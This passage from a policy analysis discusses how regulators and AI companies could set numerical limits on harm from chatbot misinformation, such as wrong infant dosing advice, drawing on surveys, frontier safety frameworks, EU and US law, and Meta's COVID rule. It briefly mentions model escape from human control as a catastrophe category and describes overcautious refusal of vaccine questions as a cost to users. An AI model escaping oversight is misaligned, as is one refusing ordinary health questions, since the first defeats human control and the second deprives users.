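Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, asked a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany how many errors they expected algorithms to make and how many they would accept. For example, interviewers asked them to imagine 100 people who could not pay their debts, and to say how many a credit-scoring system would wrongly pass as solvent and how many such mistakes would be acceptable. Other questions covered job applicants, offenders who might commit new crimes, and healthy living. On average, people expected errors in about 20% to 30% of cases and would accept them in 5% to 7%.

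For the last three topics, the researchers asked a random half of the sample about computer programs and the other half the same questions about human experts. They found no consistent difference in the number of errors people would accept. People over 29 would accept one or two fewer errors in 100 from computers than from experts, while younger people would accept about four more.

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* describes an informal poll from February 2022 in which staff at a Copenhagen hospital's radiology department set a stricter standard for AI than for humans. On average, 44 employees, including secretaries, would accept errors in 11.3% of human reports on knee arthritis but only 6.8% of AI reports. The researchers excluded one person who would accept 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that answer would raise the averages to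 about 11.7% and 8.4% and shrink the gap by more than a quarter.

The study designs may explain part of the disagreement. The Danish staff answered both questions one after the other, which invites a comparison, while each German respondent considered either computers or people. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions made by AI*, patients with macular disease, which damages central vision, ranked combinations of features, such as the error rate, the presence of a second reader, and whether the first reader was human. The error rate and the presence of a second reader mattered far more to them than whether a human or an AI read the test, and they hardly cared whether the second reader was human.

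Women in Sweden interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more forgiving of radiologists than of AI, because people make mistakes. Most expected a machine to make none at all, a standard no medical test could meet. Two of the women gave a stronger reason for being stricter with AI. They said a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, while an AI system may repeat the same mistake everywhere. That reason supports a separate limit on disasters, but not a stricter limit on errors that are unrelated to each other.

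In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian skin specialists, 30.3% said an AI system's error rate would have to match that of the best-performing dermatologist. Patients rarely see such a dermatologist, so a tool could fail this standard even if it was better than the doctor they would otherwise see.

These percentages can't be used directly as a misinformation threshold. None of the questions separated dangerous errors from trivial ones, and a 5% limit is the same as the 95% reliability standard, which is much too weak for a popular assistant. Few respondents in the German survey are likely to have realised that, at the error rates they accepted on average, a credit-scoring system would wrongly flag almost three customers for every one it flagged correctly. About 21 in 1,000 German consumers fail to repay a loan in a given year. The system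 would catch 20 of these and wrongly flag 58 reliable customers.

People give much stricter answers when asked about catastrophe. In a survey of 933 Australians that Noetel describes, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. That question involved no trade-off, and hardly anyone would ask for less safety. On questions that did include a trade-off, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and half would refuse even a 1% risk in return for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

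Even if the public clearly wants AI to be as safe as aviation, a regulator still has to choose between limiting deaths per use and limiting deaths per year. Noetel gives aviation's record as one death per 30 million flights, or about 150 deaths a year. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked one question a week, a limit of one death per 30 million answers would allow about 2,080 deaths a year, about 14 times as many as a limit of 150 deaths a year.

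### Separating the size of a risk from its acceptability

If evaluators estimate that an AI health assistant harms between 10 and 50 people a week, better data could narrow that range, and people with opposite politics should accept the result. Whether the limit should be 20 people a week is a different kind of question, because it depends on what the assistant is worth to its users and who gets hurt. Two experts can therefore agree on the estimate and disagree about the limit, or the reverse.

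How much harm people expect is easy to confuse with how much they would tolerate. An expert who calls AI misinformation intolerable may expect enormous harm or may tolerate very little. The Delphi scale builds value judgements into what looks like a factual estimate, since somebody had to decide that election interference belongs on the same level as injuries without deaths. The public surveys have the reverse problem. Germans who expected more errors also accepted more, so their stated tolerance depended partly on what they took to be normal. This fits Raman and colleagues' suspicion that years of social media have made people more tolerant of falsehood.

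A regulator could keep the questions separate by putting them to different people. Experts could estimate narrow quantities, such as how many of 1,000 parents would follow dangerously wrong dosing advice. Researchers could later check these estimates using invented scenarios. Members of the public could then judge outcomes stated in plain numbers, including the benefits. For example, they could be asked whether they would accept an assistant that put 20 people in hospital each week and kept 100 out.

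The answers would still depend on whom the regulator asked. In the German survey, people who had recently been unemployed were more willing to accept an algorithm that wrongly judged applicants suitable for a job, an error that might help them. Parents of infants might want a much lower limit on dosing errors than the average adult, who will never ask the question but may value quick answers to other questions.

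## Thresholds written in advance, and why they are hard to fix

Companies and lawmakers have written several rules that resemble a misinformation threshold, mostly without asking the public how much risk it would accept. Most of these rules concern deliberate manipulation or other kinds of disaster. Almost none of them cover a chatbot that accidentally tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine.

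### OpenAI's persuasion levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) made persuasion one of four dangers to track before releasing a model, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. It set four levels of persuasive ability.

| Level | The model is as persuasive as | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
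| Medium | Typical human writing or conversation, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Someone who could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest | Could help to control nations or extract secrets |

OpenAI promised to release a model only if safeguards kept its risk at medium or below. It called its definitions of these risk levels "speculative".

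The levels measure how persuasive a model is, whether or not its output is true. A chatbot that persuaded a million parents to vaccinate their children would score as high as one that persuaded them not to. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) mentions research from Cornell University and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. Giving a wrong dose to a parent who asked for one would barely affect the score, because the parent doesn't need to be persuaded.

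OpenAI addresses spread only by observing that a model can produce content at its level of skill for almost nothing. It takes severity from the framework's general definition of catastrophe, which is hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm to many people. The high level would also have been hard to test, because OpenAI did not explain how persuasive a country-wide change agent is. In the British experiments, a conversation with a model moved opinion by 9.4 points on average, but an evaluator couldn't tell from the definition whether that reached the high level.

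OpenAI dropped persuasion sixteen months later. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the model's ability to severe harm.
- Evaluators can measure the ability.
- The harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021.
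- The harm is either immediate or impossible to repair.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It also wrote that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

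Accidental medical misinformation would probably fail too, mainly because it is not net new. People could already find dangerous medical advice online in 2021. The framework does not specify whether separate injuries count together. If OpenAI added them up, medical misinformation might meet the severity criterion, since the earlier hypothetical service that caused ten serious injuries a day would cause 3,650 a year.

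Goldman and Kahn collected reactions to the change. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, objected that it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people who know little about AI. An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation thought the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research category. That complaint is hard to answer, because OpenAI created its research categories partly for abilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, so the difficulty of testing persuasion was a reason to put it there.

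### Harmful manipulation at Google DeepMind and in the EU

Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in severe harm. The April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) keeps almost the same definition and labels it "exploratory". It also adds lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe, though not for manipulation.

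In Google DeepMind's rule, competence means skill at manipulation. The rule describes severity as "severe scale" but gives no number. Spread matters later, when the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because a small private release may pose much less risk than a public one. Google DeepMind argues against very costly security for such models, partly because the harm develops more slowly and society can defend itself. That reasoning applies better to public propaganda than to private answers, which fact-checkers rarely see. The rule covers only misuse, so it excludes honest errors.

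The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also concentrates on manipulation. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament complained during the drafting that testing for disinformation had become voluntary. The final code of July 2025 requires signatories to assess four risks in every case, which CSET lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

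The code could still cover accidental misinformation, because signatories also have to look for risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A developer could identify mass errors in medical advice as a public-health risk, but they are not among the four risks that the code names for every signatory to assess. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for assessing risks in context, but it applies to providers of models and not to AI systems, and for misinformation the finished product often matters more than the model.

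OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, to meet the code and a Californian law. The framework puts harmful manipulation back on the company's list of risks but sets no threshold for it. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not for manipulation, which has no risk levels. It still argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

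### Policies without numbers

AI companies often set thresholds without numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

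A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall is a matter of choice. But it would score only 39% on risk analysis, which suggests that the methods are immature. The scores involve judgement, and they measure whether a company has made commitments, not whether it keeps them.

Companies may also have a legal reason to stay vague. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. The state could enforce a company's promise to harm no more than 20 people a week, but not a promise to keep risk "acceptable". Lawmakers who want numerical thresholds will probably have to set them or require companies to do so.

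### Thresholds based on the number of users

European law does set an exact figure for reach. Raman and colleagues cite the Digital Services Act, under which a platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, becomes a "very large online platform". Its owner must then assess and reduce the risks it poses to such things as public health and elections, and pay for independent audits. The law covers online platforms and search engines, so it applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot fits one of those categories.

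The AI Act uses reach less directly. A model can come under the Act's systemic-risk rules even if its developer used less computing power than the usual threshold. The criteria for applying them to such a model include whether it is available to at least 10,000 business users and how many registered end users it has, though the Act gives no figure for end users.

User numbers are easy to check, which makes them a useful trigger for closer scrutiny of misinformation, but they are a poor measure of risk. If 45 million people each ask a service one health question a month and one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, the service gives 4,500 dangerous answers a month. A service with a tenth of the users and ten times the error rate gives as many but stays far below the European threshold.

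### Catastrophe laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, sets a numerical severity threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

A misinformation disaster could be that large. In the earlier example, 120,000 parents were told the same wrong dose after a faulty update. If one in 20 followed it and harmed a child, 6,000 children would be harmed, and if one in 100 of those injuries was serious, there would be 60 serious injuries. Yet the law would not count this as a catastrophe, because it recognises only three causes: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from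 human control.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar gap when legislators passed it in June 2025. Its threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused either by weapons or by a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The gap could become national. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would build on both laws and a bill in Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

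The figures are partly arbitrary. OpenAI uses both its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and its 2026 governance framework, whose threshold starts at 50 deaths.

### Meta's rule on imminent physical harm

Meta has applied a severity threshold to accidental misinformation on Facebook and Instagram. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it removed claims that health authorities considered false and likely to contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm. It counted encouraging people to refuse a vaccine as such a risk, so "imminent" included an illness that might come months later. The word "immediate" in the Berkeley proposal has the same problem.

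Meta turned the rule into a list of about 80 specific claims. This made the rule workable because moderators could compare a post with the list instead of judging its danger themselves. Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million posts and later restored about 1.3 million of them on appeal.

Meta soon had to correct its list of claims to remove. In February 2021, it began removing claims that people had made the COVID-19 virus. It stopped in May, when the US government was taking the possibility of a laboratory origin more seriously. Meta had been too confident about the facts, but it had also removed claims that didn't meet its own threshold, since a belief about where a virus came from is unlikely to injure anybody soon.

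In July 2022, Meta asked its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its content decisions, whether to keep the rule. In April 2023, the board advised Meta to keep it while the World Health Organization's global emergency lasted, but to reassess every claim on the list. The emergency ended in May. In June, Meta withdrew the rule except in countries that still had their own emergency.

Meta's experience is encouraging in that the rule had conditions for starting and stopping, and Meta acted on both. But the rule could not apply to the headline about the doctor's death, which was true and probably reduced willingness to be vaccinated far more than the flagged falsehoods did. A list of known claims would also do little to catch a wrong dose that a chatbot invents.

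| Rule | Severity | Spread | Competence | Accidental errors by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's persuasion levels, 2023 | Catastrophe | Low cost of producing content | Persuasive skill | Not covered |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 and 2026 | "Severe scale", no number | Size of the release, considered later | Manipulative skill | Not covered |
| EU Code of Practice | No fixed number | No fixed number | Manipulative ability, among others | Only if the developer identifies the risk |
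| Digital Services Act | Part of a required assessment | 45 million monthly users | Not used | Possibly, on very large services |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Not used | Not used | Not covered |
| Meta's COVID-19 rule | Imminent physical harm | Not used | Not used | Covered once somebody posts them |

None of these rules sets a maximum rate of dangerous errors, which is the number an evaluator of a health assistant would most need.

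### Uses that appear after release

A developer can't list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. Raman and colleagues concede that it may not be straightforward to make a safety case (a structured argument that a product is safe enough) for a model with many abilities and settings.

A regulator could fix the rule in advance and leave the list of uses open. For example, the limit for infant medicine could apply to any product that receives more than 1,000 questions a week on the subject, whatever its developer intended. The company would have to count questions by subject, which is easier for its own chatbot than for a product a customer has built on its model. In that case, the customer could count them. Some harm might occur before a product reached 1,000 questions, but the low number of questions would limit it.

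This approach would not work for a model if anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer cannot see how people use such a model or withdraw it. Either the model would have to meet the limits for foreseeable sensitive uses before release, or whoever offers the product to the public would have to take on the duty.

### Facts that change in a crisis

US health officials advised healthy members of the public against wearing masks until early April 2020, when they began recommending cloth face coverings. A test based on official advice would have marked a chatbot wrong for recommending masks in March and wrong for discouraging them a few weeks later. People also ask different questions in a crisis, so confidence scores calibrated on older questions may become unreliable when they matter most.

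Graders could avoid much of this problem by judging an answer against the evidence available when the model gave it. In March 2020, a good answer would have reported the official advice and explained that the evidence was limited. Graders would not mark that March answer wrong in April, although the model would need to give a different one from then on. Every answer key should therefore have a date, and a health emergency should trigger an immediate review of the relevant questions.

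This works less well when the experts are confident and wrong. A model that repeated their view would pass, while one that questioned it for good reasons might fail. But most medical errors that are dangerous don't involve disputed science. A baby's safe dose of a common painkiller rarely changes in a month, so a threshold could start with settled questions like this and leave out contested claims.

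### Harm that is hard to trace or rarely seen

A threshold that required proof that a chatbot's answer caused an injury might never apply, because such proof is so hard to get. Regulators of physical products don't usually wait for it. The FDA's standard for emergency injectors limits how often the device fails, not how many patients die. A misinformation threshold could likewise limit the number of dangerous answers that reach users, which a company can estimate from its records. Experiments with planted errors would show the average harm per dangerous answer, so nobody would have to trace individual cases. The disadvantage is that a company might have to fix errors that its users would have ignored. Regulators could allow a looser limit for companies that show in an experiment that their users catch the mistakes.

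Rare errors are also hard to rule out before release. Showing that fewer than one answer in 50,000 is dangerous takes about 150,000 graded answers with no dangerous errors, and few developers would grade that many. But they could start with a small release and collect the rest of the evidence from real use.

Suppose the limit is 20 people harmed a week, one person in 20 acts on a dangerous answer and is harmed, and onward spread doubles the total. A test of about 30,000 answers with no dangerous errors would show that the rate is probably below one in 10,000. At that rate, the assistant could give two million answers a week and stay within the limit:

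2,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/20 × 2 = 20

Doctors could then grade about 120,000 randomly chosen answers from this first stage. If they found no dangerous errors, the combined evidence would support ten million answers a week. The evidence would hold only if the model stayed the same and the test questions were realistic, but the approach still ties the size of a release to the strength of the evidence. Raman and colleagues also favour phased releases, and expect that companies required to demonstrate safety before expanding would adopt them.

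### Baselines that get worse

Evaluators often measure marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to what already exists. The result depends on the baseline they choose. If they compare each new model with the latest models on the market, standards can fall without anyone deciding to lower them. For example, if each model may be up to 10% more dangerous than the one before it, the permitted risk after ten releases would be about 2.6 times the original. Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope" and warn that the total risk could grow exponentially.

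Some company policies allow decisions about safeguards to depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind may also consider whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. Stelling and colleagues found several companies that measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards collectively.

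The comparison can be an excuse, but it also has merit, particularly for misinformation. If the only assistant that parents can use gives a dangerous answer once in 5,000 answers, blocking a new one that does so once in 10,000 would leave them worse off. A regulator could set a fixed limit and grant a temporary exemption to a product that exceeds it but is clearly safer than what people now use. The exemption would end on a set date so that the exempted product would not become the new standard by default.

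A baseline set in the past can't drift. OpenAI compares its models' help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind defines its misuse levels relative to a world without generative AI. Such comparisons are getting harder to make for misinformation. The control group in the British medical experiment used mostly search engines and trusted websites, but many search pages now begin with an AI summary. Researchers may have to build a search page without AI for their control group, and fewer people each year will be used to such a page.

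### Harm that builds up without a crossing

SB 53 counts the harm from a single incident, OpenAI requires harm to be immediate or beyond repair, and Meta's rule required it to be imminent. All three leave out damage that accumulates from many small errors.

Limits for each company don't cap the combined harm across companies. Suppose ten companies run health assistants, and each harms 19 people a week under a limit of 20. No company crosses the threshold, but together they harm nearly 10,000 people a year. A regulator could instead set a total for the whole field and divide it among the companies according to how many health questions each one answers, much as governments cap pollution. This would suit the division of labour that Raman and colleagues propose, in which researchers and civil society evaluate the harm to society, governments decide how much is acceptable, and developers keep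 their models within that limit. The Delphi panel's estimate for false information could not serve as the total, because it is a probability of catastrophe rather than a count of people harmed.

A total works for poisonings, because hospitals can record each one, but not for trust in the news, which has no natural unit and which politicians, newspapers and social media also affect. A fall in surveyed trust is a good reason to open an inquiry but a poor reason to halt one company's model, since nobody could show how much of the fall that model had caused.

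### The free-expression objection

The most serious objection to a strict threshold is that it could do more damage than the errors it prevents. The Online Information Advisory Committee, which does not speak for the regulator Ofcom, made this argument in October 2026. It observed that disinformation and misinformation are, in plain language, deceptions and mistakes, so asking what Ofcom is doing about online misinformation is much like asking what it is doing about people being wrong on the internet. The committee thinks no society could eliminate such mistakes and remain open.

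The British government has already dropped a broad severity threshold. A 2021 draft bill would have let Ofcom regulate legal content that risked "a significant adverse physical or psychological impact" on an ordinary adult. The government expected this to cover some misinformation. It removed these powers in late 2022, before the Online Safety Act became law.

Stopping a developer's chatbot from inventing doses does not silence anyone, unlike stopping a person from posting an opinion. But the committee points out that freedom of expression in British law includes the freedom to receive ideas, so users lose something if an overcautious company makes its model refuse every question about vaccine side effects. They may lose most where a government decides which claims are false, because it could use the same power to suppress an embarrassing truth.

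The committee recognises that false information can cause harm. It sets out stark warnings from the security services and Parliament, and it supports focused work on specific harms such as financial fraud. This is compatible with a narrow version of the Berkeley threshold. A limit on dangerous dosing errors requires little official control over opinion, whereas a limit on "pollution of the information ecosystem" would require a great deal and is much harder to defend. Any threshold should also count unnecessary refusals as errors, so that a company can't meet it by making its model useless.

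### Safety margins, imperfect thresholds and revision

Because of the uncertainty, Raman and colleagues would set thresholds at the point where an increase in risk is "substantial", before it becomes severe, but they would not treat every detectable increase as intolerable. They would also set some thresholds without counting safeguards, because people can often get round them. Leaving out safeguards makes sense for weapons but is too strict for accidental misinformation. A parent who wants the right dose of a medicine has no reason to disable a warning or a checking program, so a company could fairly receive credit for safeguards it has shown to work.

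The size of a margin should depend on what is uncertain. Suppose a regulator halves the limit of 20 people harmed a week to 10, and a company meets the lower limit by assuming that each person tells 0.5 others. If the true figure is 0.9, the harm is five times what the company estimated, and 50 people are harmed each week. Keeping the harm within the original limit of 20 would have required a working limit of four. A margin that large might keep a useful product off the market, and an experiment on how often people repeat medical advice could cost less than the lost benefit.

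Existing frameworks contain simpler precautions. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" slightly before each critical level, to catch a model that might reach it before the next assessment. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. A misinformation rule could work the same way, with closer monitoring at 5 injuries a week, limits on new users at 10, and a halt to medical answers at 20.

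An imperfect numerical threshold can itself cause harm, because a company may treat a limit of 20 as permission to harm 19, or may improve only the kinds of answer that the test covers. But a company without a number still accepts some level of risk, which outsiders can't see. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible. That is a strong reason to prefer a "good, not perfect" threshold for a narrow field such as infant medicine, where evaluators can recognise a dangerous error. The case is much weaker for politics or trust in the media, where a number would look precise without measuring anything that people agree on.

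Thresholds also need rules for changing them. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. OpenAI records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. For a health assistant, those conditions could include a 25% rise in users, a major update to the model, a declared health emergency, or a serious injury that doctors link to one of the assistant's answers.

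Tightening a threshold should be easier than loosening it. An evaluator could impose a stricter limit at once when new evidence suggests danger, and review it after three months. A company that wanted a looser limit would first have to publish its evidence and wait for outside comment. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. A waiting period would give outsiders time to object before such a change took effect.
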